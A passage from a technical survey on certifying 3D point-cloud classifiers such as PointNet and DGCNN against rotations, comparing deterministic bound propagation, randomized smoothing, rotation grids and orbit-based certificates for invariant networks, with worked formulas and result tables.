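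With ordinary training, the same design had no certificates when all 192 coordinates of the 64 points could move independently by up to 0.01. A 60-degree rotation moves points much further, by 1 unit for a point at distance 1 from the axis, but it is easier to certify because a single angle determines how every coordinate moves, and the linear bounds preserve that dependence.

The 95.7% figure is not a result for clouds of ordinary size. Lorenz and colleagues give no ±60-degree result for 1,024 points, and without splitting they certified only 37.1% of objects of that size at ±3 degrees. Splitting would presumably raise that figure, but it is not known by how much. They did obtain good results with 1,024 points in part segmentation, where the network labels each point with a part of the object, such as a wing. They certified 95.5% of the correctly labelled points for ±5 degrees about the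 vertical.

### Objects that are neither certified nor broken

A proof can fail even when no rotation in the range changes the label, as happened with two of the three sets of bounds in the toy network. When a real proof fails, the next step is to split the failing piece of the range further and search it for a rotation that changes the label. If neither succeeds, it remains unknown whether a rotation in the range can change the object's label.

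Earlier attack results help estimate how many objects are neither certified nor misclassified under attack. When Zhao and colleagues limited their pure-rotation attack to 5.6 degrees per axis, it changed the label of 18% of PointNet's correctly classified objects. Lorenz and colleagues certified 58.7% at 5 degrees per axis. If the two networks were equally robust, nearly a quarter of the objects would be in neither group. The networks differ in details, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

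There is probably more room for better proofs than Lorenz and colleagues assumed. They cite the 95% success rate that Zhao and colleagues report within 2.81 degrees and conclude that certificates for the same network could not reach beyond such small angles, but most of that success came from deforming the objects.

Shearing shifts a point sideways in proportion to its height, so the new position is linear in the amount of shear and the Taylor error is zero. Certification still fell from 93.5% to 70.7% when the allowed shear rose from 0.02 to 0.03. The enclosure of the points cannot explain this drop, so either the label really changes for some of these objects or the bounds loosen inside the network.

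### DeepG and its successors

Lorenz and colleagues also extended an older method, DeepG, from images to point clouds. DeepG samples some angles, computes the coordinate (or, in an image, the brightness of a pixel) at each, and fits the line that lies closest below the samples, rather than using derivatives at the middle of the range. The true curve may still dip below the line between samples, so DeepG computes a limit L on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. If the gap is r at the middle of an interval of width w, it is at least r − Lw/2 throughout the interval. The program keeps dividing the interval with the lowest bound until the estimate is accurate enough, then lowers the line as far as needed to keep it below the curve. A similar calculation gives the upper line.

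The two methods certified almost the same objects. The largest difference was for a strong twist combined with a 1-degree turn, where DeepG's bounds certified 16.3% and the Taylor bounds 7.6%. The Taylor bounds are much faster to compute:

| Transformation | Points | Taylor | DeepG in 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about three axes, ±1° | 64 | 0.009 s | 0.39 s |
| Twist, taper and rotation | 64 | 0.065 s | 65 s |
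| Rotation about the vertical axis | 300,000 | 0.10 s | 1,502 s |

In the last row, the Taylor program is more than 14,000 times faster than DeepG, even though it ran on one thread and DeepG on 16. These times cover only the enclosure of the points, so the result for 300,000 points doesn't mean that anyone certified a classifier on a cloud of that size. With 64 points, the proof through the network took about a minute, so the choice of program hardly affects the total time for ordinary rotations, but it matters for combinations of several transformations.

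For images, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) removed the slow steps from DeepG. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise one could raise it. Their program, Super-DeepG, therefore tries each sample as the touching point, computes the best slope from a formula and keeps the best line. It also replaces the repeated division with a fixed grid of small pieces. A graphics processor can then handle all pixels at once.

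For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of the test images. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds. The new formulas account for only part of this 526-fold speedup, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU.

In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, Super-DeepG certified more digits when the range of rotations was split into smaller pieces, with 86% certified for 6-degree pieces and 98% for 1-degree pieces. Making the grid for correcting the line a hundred times finer brought only marginal gains. The competing method of *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel more tightly, with several connected lines, and certified 91% with 6-degree pieces, but it took 28 seconds per image. Super-DeepG's simpler bounds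 on 1-degree pieces were faster and certified more digits.

Splitting the range into smaller pieces can't fully replace linear bounds. FGV, a fast verifier that uses constant bounds, levelled off at certifying 23% of small colour photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree. Super-DeepG certified 65% with 1-degree pieces. But FGV matched Super-DeepG on networks trained specifically for FGV's kind of proof.

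Super-DeepG's formulas for the line add little in 3D. They handle pixels, whose brightness changes irregularly as the image turns, whereas the coordinates of a rotating point follow a smooth curve that the Taylor bounds already enclose in one pass. Super-DeepG's practice of running many small pieces in parallel on a graphics processor does carry over, and could make 1,024-point clouds practical for turns about one axis. However, the number of pieces would still grow exponentially with the number of axes. For 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories, Super-DeepG needed pieces of 0.02 degrees to certify 18% of images at ±5 degrees. That is 500 pieces per image for rotation about one axis, and three axes at the same fineness would take 125 million.

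### Verifiers that can handle T-Nets

A T-Net computes a matrix from the point cloud, and the network multiplies the points by it. Both factors vary with the input, so the product is not linear. *3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) bounds such products with a method from transformer verification. If the factors p and q are at least l and m respectively, then (p − l)(q − m) cannot be negative. Expanding this gives the linear lower bound pq ≥ mp + lq − lm, and a similar argument gives an upper bound. At the centre of the range, the two bounds are 0.02 apart when p and q lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and 2 apart when they lie between −1 and 1.

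Mu and colleagues certified robustness to displacements of the points, not to rotations. For a nine-layer PointNet without T-Nets, with 64 points and average pooling, they certified an average displacement of 0.0044 per coordinate, compared with 0.0034 for 3DCertify. Each step of the search for the largest certifiable displacement took 9 seconds, while 3DCertify took 92.

The published results for maximum pooling and T-Nets need an independent check. The formula uses the input with the largest upper limit as an upper bound on the maximum. In the two-value example that input is x₂, but when x₁ is 0.25 and x₂ is 0, the maximum is 0.25, which exceeds x₂. A program that followed the formula could issue false certificates.

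In one set of T-Net results, the smallest certified displacement is 0.021, but the smallest successful attack moved coordinates by only 0.01. If both figures cover the same objects, at least one certificate is false. The pooling formula can't be the cause, because that network uses average pooling. The average certified displacements with T-Nets are also implausibly large, reaching 0.55 per coordinate for objects of radius 1, about 40 times the figure for a comparable network without T-Nets.

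Other deterministic work has moved from rotation to changes in individual points. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) converts a classifier into one whose label is guaranteed to stay the same as long as an adversary adds, deletes or modifies fewer than a certain number of points. A rotation moves nearly every point, so it usually exceeds that number.

### Networks still out of reach

No published verifier appears to give deterministic rotation certificates for PointNet with T-Nets, PointNet++, DGCNN or Point Transformer. The product bounds could in principle extend 3DCertify to T-Nets, but they become loose when both factors vary widely, and a T-Net's matrix may vary considerably as the object rotates.

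PointNet++ pools repeatedly over small neighbourhoods, so each pooling step has fewer inputs but the losses accumulate over several layers. The verifier could fix each point's neighbours in advance, because rotation preserves all distances and so, apart from ties, the neighbours are the same at every angle.

DGCNN chooses new neighbours after each layer according to learned features, which change with the rotation angle, so a proof would have to cover every neighbour list that might occur. Point Transformer's attention multiplies pairs of varying features. If each of 1,024 points attended to all the others, every layer would contain about a million such products. Restricting attention to nearby points reduces that number, but the products are still nonlinear.

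For networks of this size, the available certificates over a range of rotations come from randomized smoothing and are probabilistic.

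## Certifying a range of rotations by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it can be applied to networks of any complexity. It certifies the majority vote of the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an object. If the winning label leads by enough, a small change to the object can't make a different label win.

### A vote over noisy copies

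Randomized smoothing turns the original network, called the base network g, into a smoothed classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the cloud X and returns the label that g is most likely to give the noisy cloud. For a neural network, this probability has no usable formula, so a program estimates it by sampling. The program uses g to label, say, 1,000 noisy copies of X, counts the votes for the top label, and computes a lower confidence bound p on that label's true probability. At a confidence level of 99.9%, p has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.

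Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that f keeps its label under every displacement whose norm is less than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal number is below 2.33 in 99% of cases. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.233. If p is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

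| Votes for the top label, out of 1,000 | p at 99.9% confidence | Radius for σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.551 | 0.013 |
| 900 | 0.867 | 0.111 |
| 990 | 0.976 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.246 |

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 2.46σ, because 1,000 samples are too few to establish a probability above 0.993 at this confidence. A unanimous vote of 10,000 samples takes ten times the computation and increases the radius by 30%, to 3.20σ.

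### Why σ and p determine the radius

Suppose g labels 99% of the noisy copies of X as chairs. If an adversary moves X by a displacement D, the noisy copies scatter around X + D instead. The share labeled as chairs then depends on where the other 1% lies in the space of point clouds. We can't tell this from the vote, so the proof assumes the location that reduces the share most.

The further a noisy copy lies in the direction of D, the more its probability grows when X moves to X + D. So in the worst case, all the non-chairs lie as far as possible in that direction, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to D. The region beyond the boundary holds 1% of the noisy copies of X, so the boundary is 2.33σ from X. The move shortens this distance to 2.33σ − ‖D‖, and the share of chairs falls to Φ(2.33 − ‖D‖/σ). This share stays above one half until ‖D‖ reaches 2.33σ, where X + D lies on the boundary.

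Schuchardt and Günnemann make this argument for point clouds, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing to find the worst case. They call the certificate tight, meaning that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than p.

### Randomizing the angle

Adding noise to the coordinates is poorly suited to rotation, because rotation moves all the points together. For turns about a single axis, a program can randomize the angle instead. Turning an object by α and then by a random angle ε is the same as turning it by α + ε, so the adversary's turn only shifts the distribution of angles. The proof above then applies in one dimension, with σ measured in degrees. If σ is 30 degrees and p is 0.99, the label of f stays the same for every turn of less than about 70 degrees in either direction. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of points, because the adversary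 controls only one angle.

*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) uses this method for rotations about the vertical axis, and for shearing and twisting, whose amounts also add when they are applied in succession. It reports the largest gain for twisting. For twists of up to 20 degrees, its certified accuracy is 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for the deterministic method of Lorenz and colleagues.

*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) draws the angle uniformly between −λ and λ. If the adversary turns the object by δ, the range of angles shifts by δ, and a fraction δ/(2λ) of it falls outside the original range. The top label's probability p can drop by at most that fraction, so it stays above 1/2 as long as δ is less than λ(2p − 1). For λ = 60 degrees and p = 0.99, the limit is 58.8 degrees.

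When λ is 180 degrees, the random angles are spread evenly over the full circle, so shifting them does not change their distribution. The smoothed classifier is therefore exactly invariant to every rotation about that axis, whatever p is, although the formula gives a limit of only 176 degrees for p = 0.99. With Gaussian angles and 1,000 samples, certifying the full circle requires a σ of at least 73 degrees, even if every vote agrees.

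### Three angles at once

Rotations about different axes don't add. As Chu and colleagues point out, turning an object 10 degrees about the x axis and then 10 degrees about the y axis is not the same as turning it 20 degrees about the diagonal between those axes. If the program randomizes three angles, a rotation by the adversary changes the shape of the distribution of poses as well as shifting its centre.

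For rotations about three axes, the theorem behind 3DeformRS therefore guarantees less than it seems to. It compares two votes on the original object, one with random angles centred on zero and the other with the same random angles plus δ. But a deployed classifier receives an object that the adversary has already rotated, and then applies its own random rotation. For example, the adversary might turn the point (0, 1, 0) by 90 degrees about z, and the random rotation might be 90 degrees about x. 3DeformRS adds the angles and applies the x turn first, which moves the point to (0, 0, 1). In deployment the adversary's turn comes first, and the point ends up at (−1, 0, 0).

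Pérez and colleagues describe a certificate over the parameters as equivalent to one over the input. This is correct for a single axis, where the order of the turns doesn't matter, but their argument doesn't establish it for three axes. The discrepancy is small for small angles, but a valid certificate would still have to allow for it. For example, swapping the order of two 10-degree turns about perpendicular axes changes the final pose by about 1.7 degrees.

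Their three-axis limits apply to the sum of the absolute values of the three angles. The table shows average certified limits, converted from radians to degrees. CurveNet is a network that gathers features along sequences of points on the object.

| Network | ModelNet40, vertical axis | ModelNet40, sum over three axes | ScanObjectNN, vertical axis | ScanObjectNN, sum over three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
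| PointNet | 151° | 12° | 17° | 9° |
| PointNet++ | 83° | 14° | 22° | 13° |
| DGCNN | 74° | 15° | 18° | 11° |
| CurveNet | 44° | 19° | 29° | 17° |

PointNet's 151 degrees reflects its training, since it was the only one of the four models trained with rotations about the vertical axis, and only on ModelNet40. It had no such training on the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, and its limit there was the lowest of the four. When Pérez and colleagues retrained PointNet++ and DGCNN on deformed objects, the certificates against the same deformation grew, while ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

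### Covering the gaps in a grid

Chu and colleagues certify rotations about arbitrary axes without relying on adding angles. They return to Gaussian noise on the coordinates. For each rotation in a finite grid, they rotate the object, take the vote and compute the certified radius. They then show that every other rotation in the range produces a point cloud within the certified radius of one of these rotated clouds.

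The last step needs a bound on how far a small extra rotation moves the cloud. Suppose a rotation differs from the nearest grid rotation by an angle θ. A point at distance d from the origin then moves along an arc no longer than θd, and the straight line between its two positions is no longer than the arc. Squaring these distances, summing over the points and taking the root gives

displacement ≤ θ‖X‖.

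If θ‖X‖ is less than the radius r at the nearest grid rotation, the label is the same at both rotations. If this holds throughout every gap between grid rotations, and all the grid rotations give the same label, the label is constant over the whole range.

The grid consists of evenly spaced axes and, for each axis, evenly spaced angles. If neighbouring axes and angles are about 1/M of their range apart, the number of grid rotations grows as M³. The spacing must be even because randomly placed rotations could leave gaps that are too wide.

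Lorenz and colleagues instead limit the turns about three axes separately. To compare results, Chu and colleagues prove that three such turns of at most φ each combine into a single rotation of at most 2φ. Their certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis therefore also covers ±5 degrees per axis. The 2φ bound is slightly loose, since three turns of 5 degrees combine into at most about 9 degrees.

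### Ten million grid points

Schuchardt and Günnemann give an average norm ‖X‖ of 19.17 for point clouds in ModelNet40. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, each grid rotation therefore covers its surroundings up to an angle of 0.233/19.17, or 0.0121 radians (about 0.7 degrees). By the volume formula for rotations, a region of that radius fills about one part in 10.6 million of rotation space, so covering all rotations takes at least about ten million grid points, even if the regions did not overlap.

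The published grid would need many more points, because it uses as many axes for tiny angles as for large ones and so is far too dense near the unrotated pose. With the same numbers, the formula of Chu and colleagues gives about 300 million points, or roughly 220 million with the tighter bound they use in practice.

Each grid point also needs its own vote, which uses 10,000 samples. Ten million grid points therefore require about 10¹¹ runs of the network per object. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, this would take about four months.

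Smaller clouds need far fewer grid points. The norm grows with the square root of the number of points, so a cloud of 64 points has a norm of about 4.8, and the same radius covers 2.8 degrees. Covering all rotations then takes at least 165,000 grid points, and covering rotations of up to 15 degrees takes only about 160. Chu and colleagues found that certified accuracy tends to rise with the number of points, but they tested this for rotations about the vertical axis, where the program randomizes the angle. For general rotations, more points require a finer grid unless the network can tolerate more noise.

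Chu and colleagues also divide the permitted 0.1% error probability by the number of grid points, because a single false bound can invalidate the certificate. If each of ten million bounds had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, thousands of them probably would be. Dividing the error reduces the radius only slightly. With 10,000 unanimous votes and an error probability of one in ten billion per grid point, the radius is 2.83σ, compared with 3.20σ without the division.

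A grid is therefore practical for rotations of 10 or 15 degrees on small clouds, but infeasible for every possible rotation of a full-sized cloud.

### Voting over every orientation

A simpler method can, in principle, cover all rotations. The program draws R uniformly from SO(3), and f returns the most common label of g(XRᵀ). If an adversary first rotates the object by S, the copies become X(RS)ᵀ, and RS is also uniformly distributed. Each label therefore has the same probability for every rotation of the object, so f is exactly invariant without a grid or a radius. This is the average over SO(3) from the discussion of built-in invariance, but with votes instead of scores.

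The program only has to establish which label is most probable. If 550 of 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on its probability exceeds one half at 99.9% confidence, and that label is f's output for the whole orbit. If g is also invariant to the order of the points, f satisfies claim A. The proof requires uniformly distributed rotations, which drawing three uniform Euler angles does not produce.

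Neither TPC nor 3DeformRS smooths this way over all three axes. Doing so lowers accuracy, because g has to recognize an object from most directions and can no longer benefit from the object's usual pose. Even after training on all orientations, Point Transformer v2 was less accurate on ModelNet40 than RIConv++, which needs only one run per object. A vote over all orientations makes most sense for someone who has to keep an existing network.

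### Reported certificates

The table compares the deterministic results of Lorenz and colleagues with the two smoothing methods. All the networks are versions of PointNet tested on ModelNet40. The deterministic and 3DeformRS columns give shares of the correctly classified objects, except for the "over 90%" entries, which are read from a published curve of certified accuracy. The "converted" column gives the certified accuracies that Chu and colleagues calculated from the deterministic results.

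| Rotation | Points | Deterministic | Deterministic, converted | TPC, certified accuracy | 3DeformRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, ±3° | 128 | 81.1% | 69.4% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Vertical, ±3° | 1,024 | 37.1% | 32.3% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Vertical, ±20° | 64 | 96.7% | 81.8% | 84.2% | over 90% |
| Vertical, ±60° | 64 | 95.7% | 81.0% | 83.8% | over 90% |
| Vertical, ±180° | 64 | none | none | 81.3% | over 90% |
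| Three axes, ±2° each | 64 | 69.6% | 61.6% | 81.4% | not comparable |
| Three axes, ±5° each | 64 | 58.7% | 49.6% | 69.2% | not comparable |
| Any axis, up to 15° | 64 | none | none | 55.5% | not comparable |

The advantage of smoothing is clearest at 1,024 points. Pérez and colleagues used the same trained weights as Lorenz and colleagues, so the difference between 100% for smoothing and 37.1% for the deterministic method comes from the certification method. But the deterministic figures at ±3 degrees come from runs that didn't split the range, and splitting it would raise them. With 64 points, 3DeformRS certified 97.8% at ±3 degrees, while the deterministic program certified 99% when Pérez and colleagues ran it with the range split into 2-degree pieces.

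There is little evidence that TPC certifies more objects than the deterministic method for rotations about the vertical axis with 64 points. The converted figures are about 0.85 times the published ones, which is equivalent to assuming that the network classified 85% of the test objects correctly. An accuracy of 92% fits the published percentages better, and it gives a deterministic certified accuracy of 89% at ±20 degrees and 88% at ±60 degrees, above TPC's 84.2% and 83.8%. The two papers used different random samples of objects, so neither ordering is strong evidence that one method certifies more.

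For rotations about three axes, TPC stays ahead under either assumption, with 69.2% against at most 54% at ±5 degrees. (At ±2 degrees, the conversion starts from 72.8%, not the 69.6% in the table.) Part of this lead may come from differences in training. Chu and colleagues trained a separate PointNet for each transformation on randomly transformed objects, with an extra loss that rewards consistent predictions, while Lorenz and colleagues used ordinary training with rotations about the vertical axis.

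A better base network also helps. Replacing PointNet with CurveNet raised TPC's certified accuracy from 81.3% to 85.4% for all rotations about the vertical axis, and from 64.3% to 86.2% for twists of up to 180 degrees.

TPC can also certify general linear maps, which can stretch an object as well as rotate it. The adversary multiplies every point by I + A, where the Frobenius norm of A is limited. With a limit of 0.2, which includes all rotations of up to about 8 degrees, certified accuracy was 59.9%. The second attack of Zhao and colleagues uses such maps, but many of them exceed this limit.

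### Relying on the vote

A certificate for f does not apply to a single run of g. If p is 0.99, g may mislabel up to 1% of the random copies, and an adversary who can submit objects directly to g may find one of them. The deployed vote must use the same noise as the certificate, which requires hundreds or thousands of runs of g per prediction.

The deployed vote is also only a sample, so it can return the wrong label near the edge of the certified radius, where the guaranteed probability of the correct label is barely above one half. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below 0.1% with 1,000 copies, the true probability should be at least about 0.55. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, this requirement shortens the usable radius from 0.233 to 0.220. A program can also abstain when the vote is close, but an adversary may then be able to force it to abstain.

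Another weakness of the comparison between 3DeformRS and the deterministic method is that Pérez and colleagues tried up to 18 noise widths and kept the largest certified limit for each object. Each width defines a different smoothed classifier, and a program that picked the best width for each input might pick a different one after an adversary rotated the object. The combined figures therefore don't describe a single classifier that someone could deploy. Choosing the best of 18 bounds, each with a 0.1% chance of error, also raises the possible chance of error to 1.8% per object, unless the 0.1% is divided among the bounds.

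Smoothing is still much faster than the deterministic proofs. On the same processor, 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise width, regardless of the angle, so 18 widths take 12 minutes. The deterministic program took nearly four hours for turns of up to 1 degree and 25 hours for turns of up to 10 degrees. Pérez and colleagues report a twentyfold speedup for large angles, assuming 100 widths. Running the deterministic proofs in parallel, as Super-DeepG does for images, could narrow this gap for a single axis.

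Chu and colleagues report a time of 9.56 milliseconds per object for rotations of up to 15 degrees about any axis. This figure probably covers one vote and not the whole certificate, because at σ = 0.1 the grid for that range requires well over a million runs of the network.

### Choosing a network that tolerates the randomness

Smoothing can only certify what the base network gets right on altered copies, so recent benchmarks of accuracy on such copies help predict how many objects it can certify. If a network labels a share a of all noisy copies correctly, averaged over the test set, then at most a/0.99 of the objects can have a correct label with p = 0.99. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a share of 30.3% for RIConv++ at σ = 0.05 after ordinary training, so at most 31% of the test objects could receive correct certificates at p = 0.99, with a radius of 0.116, half that of the worked example.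 Their training on noisy and partial copies raises this limit to 84%.

A similar limit applies to votes over all orientations, where the correct label needs more than half the votes. The pretrained encoder PointBERT had an accuracy of 25.3% on randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects, so the correct label can have a majority for at most 51% of the objects, and the real share is probably much lower. Anyone who plans to certify such an encoder by smoothing should first retrain it on the rotations or noise that the vote will use.

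## Certifying rotation and reordering together with displaced, added or removed points

Covering every rotation with a grid took ten million votes per object, because the base network could change its label whenever the object rotated. If the base network is invariant, one vote is enough. The resulting guarantee, claim C, covers every rotation and every order of the points, combined with any small displacement of the points.

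### A distance that ignores pose and order

Claim C needs a measure of change that ignores pose and order, unlike the row-by-row Frobenius distance d(X, X′). Schuchardt and colleagues derived a replacement d̂, for tasks with a symmetry group G, from three requirements:

- Transforming the altered object makes no difference: d̂(X, gX′) = d̂(X, X′) for every g in G.
- Objects that were close stay close: d̂(X, X′) ≤ d(X, X′). Two scans that differ only by sensor noise therefore remain near each other.
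- Among all functions that satisfy both conditions, d̂ is the largest. Otherwise d̂ = 0 would qualify.

Only one function meets all three. For every g, d̂(X, X′) equals d̂(X, gX′), which is at most d(X, gX′). So d̂(X, X′) cannot exceed the smallest value of d(X, gX′) over the group. That smallest value satisfies both conditions itself, so it is the answer:

d̂(X, X′) = min d(X, gX′) over all g in G.

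If G consists of rotations, shifts and reorderings, d̂ is the registration distance. The same formula works for other measures of change, such as the number of altered points.

A prediction f(X) is robust in this sense if f gives the same label to every cloud P(X + D)Rᵀ with ‖D‖ ≤ ε. Displacing the points before or after rotating the object gives the same definition, because rotation doesn't change the size of D. If the task has no symmetries, this is ordinary robustness. The task determines the symmetry group, so a network that lacks invariance to that group can fail the definition even at ε = 0.

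### An invariant network with an ordinary certificate

Suppose f is invariant and an ordinary certificate shows that no displacement up to ε changes its label for X. Then

f(P(X + D)Rᵀ) = f(X + D) = f(X).

The first equality follows from the invariance and the second from the certificate. The argument requires no search over rotations or orders, and it works with any kind of displacement certificate.

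Some existing certificates therefore cover more than their authors claimed. Lorenz and colleagues certified a PointNet against shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate of 64 points. PointNet doesn't depend on the order of the points, so each certificate also holds for all 64! orders. Schuchardt and colleagues extend 3DVerifier's average certified displacement of 0.959 for PointNet to reordered points in the same way. The extension is valid, but it relies on 3DVerifier's published results, which need an independent check.

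PointNet is not invariant to rotation, so neither example covers a rotated object. In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues knew of no specialized method for certifying networks with continuous symmetries such as rotation. Randomized smoothing works for these networks because it requires only the outputs of the base network g.

### Votes that preserve the symmetry

Smoothing certifies the vote f, so f has to be invariant too. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate has the same distribution after rotation and reordering. Adding noise to PXRᵀ therefore produces the same distribution of clouds as adding noise to X and then rotating and reordering the result. An invariant g gives the same output with or without the rotation and reordering, so every label has the same probability for X and PXRᵀ. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved this for rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings.

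Schuchardt and colleagues turned the argument into a general test with two conditions. The distribution of altered copies must transform with the input, and so must the rule that turns the outputs into a prediction. A majority vote over category labels always meets the second condition, because the labels stay the same when the object turns. The table applies the first condition to several kinds of randomness, assuming that g is fully invariant.

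| Random change to each copy | Reordering | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, same σ everywhere | preserved | preserved |
| Uniform or Laplace noise on each coordinate | preserved | only the 24 rotations that carry the axes onto one another |
| Gaussian noise with a larger σ for height | preserved | turns about the vertical, but not general tilts |
| Random change of size | preserved | preserved |
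| Random twist about the vertical | preserved | turns about the vertical, but not general tilts |

The last row shows a limit of the twisting certificates of Chu and colleagues. Their program twists each copy about a fixed vertical axis. If an adversary twists a bottle slightly and then lays it on its side, the program twists it about a different line through the bottle than the adversary did, so the certificate no longer applies, even if the base network is invariant.

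Gaussian smoothing also repairs some gaps in the invariance proofs for g. Apart from rounding, noisy copies have equal principal axes or tied neighbours with probability zero, so these exceptions don't affect the vote's probabilities. Those probabilities change smoothly as the points move, even when a standard pose jumps. A random start for farthest-point sampling is also harmless if the program draws it uniformly and afresh for each copy, because every row is then equally likely. Starting at the first row remains a fault because the vote can still depend on which point comes first.

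Schuchardt and colleagues tested smoothed versions of PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet40. With σ = 0.05, the models classified 88% and 90.4% of objects correctly. With σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 75.5% and 79.9%, but the certificates extended to displacements of up to 0.8. Both networks are invariant only to order, so these certificates cover reordering and displacement but not rotation.

For a task with full rotational symmetry, Schuchardt and colleagues predicted the forces on a molecule's atoms. These forces should rotate with the molecule, so the definition of robustness rotates the predictions back before comparing them. The program returns the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of the sampled predictions, instead of a majority label. For atoms displaced by up to 2 femtometres in total, the average bound on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's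 average error. But 2 femtometres is less than a fifty-thousandth of the length of a typical chemical bond, so the result mainly shows that the method works for a continuous symmetry.

### Extending a certificate over the orbit

Schuchardt and Günnemann call the combined guarantee an orbit-based certificate. It takes the set of inputs that an existing certificate covers and adds every transformed version of each one (its orbit). The one-line proof is that if f(Z) is "chair" and f is invariant, f also classifies every transformed version of Z as a chair.

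In the earlier example with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius of 0.233 covered rotations of only about 0.7 degrees. If the base network is invariant, the same vote certifies every rotation combined with point displacements up to the full radius of 0.233.

An allowance of 0.233 is still small for an object of radius 1. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, it lets each point move by 0.233/√1,024, or about 0.007. An adversary who moves only one point can move it by 0.233, roughly twice the spacing between neighbouring points on a sphere of that radius.

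Certification requires modest computation. Schuchardt and Günnemann made PointNet and DGCNN invariant by averaging their scores over principal-axis poses. On one graphics processor, drawing and classifying 11,000 noisy copies of a ModelNet40 object took 1.6 seconds with PointNet and 25 seconds with DGCNN. They used 1,000 of the copies to choose the label and the other 10,000 to compute the certificate.

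These two networks average over all eight sign choices of the axes, so they also give mirror images the same label. Schuchardt and Günnemann present the results as certificates for rotations and shifts, but the guarantee also covers reflections. A third network combines the poses by attention and uses only those that are true rotations.

### Testing whether an altered object is covered

A certificate for X holds whether or not anyone computes a registration distance, which is needed only to check whether the certificate covers a particular altered cloud X′.

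If the matching of the points is known, the best rotation has an exact formula. Expanding the square gives

‖X′Rᵀ − X‖² = ‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(RM), where M = X′ᵀX

and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition writes the 3-by-3 matrix M as USVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and S is diagonal with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ 0. The best rotation is R = V diag(1, 1, q)Uᵀ, with q = 1 or −1 chosen to make det R = 1. The smallest squared distance is then

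‖X′‖² + ‖X‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + q s₃).

If reflections are allowed, q is always 1. If shifts are allowed, the program first moves both centroids to the origin.

For the four-point corner and its mirror image, M is diagonal with entries −1, 4 and 9. The singular values are 9, 4 and 1, and q = −1 because det M is negative. Both clouds have a squared norm of 14, so the squared distance is 28 − 2(9 + 4 − 1) = 4. With this matching, no rotation brings the mirror image within a distance of less than 2 from the original.

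The table compares this with the corner's other versions, keeping the corner point at the origin.

| Altered version | Row by row | Best rotation, rows matched as listed | Best rotation and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn about z | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |
| The same turn, rows 2 and 3 swapped | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Mirror image | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

When the rows are swapped, even the best rotation does not reduce the distance until the program finds the right matching. For the mirror image, matching the arm of length 1 with the arm of length 2, and vice versa, lowers the distance from 2 to 1.41.

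If the rotation is known instead, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching in polynomial time. When both are unknown, no efficient exact method is known, but the test doesn't require one. Any rotation and matching that bring X′ within the certified radius prove that X′ is covered, because the registration distance is no larger than the distance they give. A program can alternate between the two exact steps, finding the best matching for the current rotation and then the best rotation for that matching. The distance never increases, though the search may stop before reaching the best solution.

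A failed search therefore doesn't prove that an input lies outside the certificate. With a radius of 1.5, a search that kept the original matching would not settle whether the certificate covers the mirrored corner, while a better search would show that it does. A certificate of that radius would also be too large for any task in which the two mirror forms have different labels.

### The tight certificate

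The Gaussian radius comes from a worst-case classifier with a flat boundary. Such a boundary usually breaks the symmetry, so the radius is too conservative for an invariant network. Schuchardt and Günnemann instead looked for the worst case among invariant classifiers that correctly label at least a share p of the noisy copies of X. Their certificate is tight, meaning that no stronger guarantee follows from p and invariance alone.

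For shifts, the tight certificate is the same as the orbit-based one. After the best shift, each column of the remaining displacement D sums to zero. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to D. Adding the same vector b to every row of a cloud changes its inner product with D by the dot product of b and D's column sums, which is zero, so shifting a cloud doesn't move it towards or away from the boundary. The worst-case classifier is therefore already shift-invariant, and considering only shift-invariant classifiers doesn't improve the certificate.

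Without the invariance requirement, the worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary. Rotating a point cloud can move it across that boundary, so this classifier cannot be rotation-invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that the tight certificate is strictly stronger than one that ignores invariance whenever X′ is not a rotated copy of X and p lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The worst rotation-invariant classifier uses the quantity

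β_X(Z) = average over all rotations R of exp(⟨ZRᵀ, X⟩/σ²),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a noisy cloud Z, the ratio β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) measures how much better X′ explains Z than X does when the orientation is unknown. The classifier gives the correct label if the ratio is at most κ, with κ chosen so that a share p of the noisy copies of X pass. The label of X′ is certified if more than half of its noisy copies pass too.

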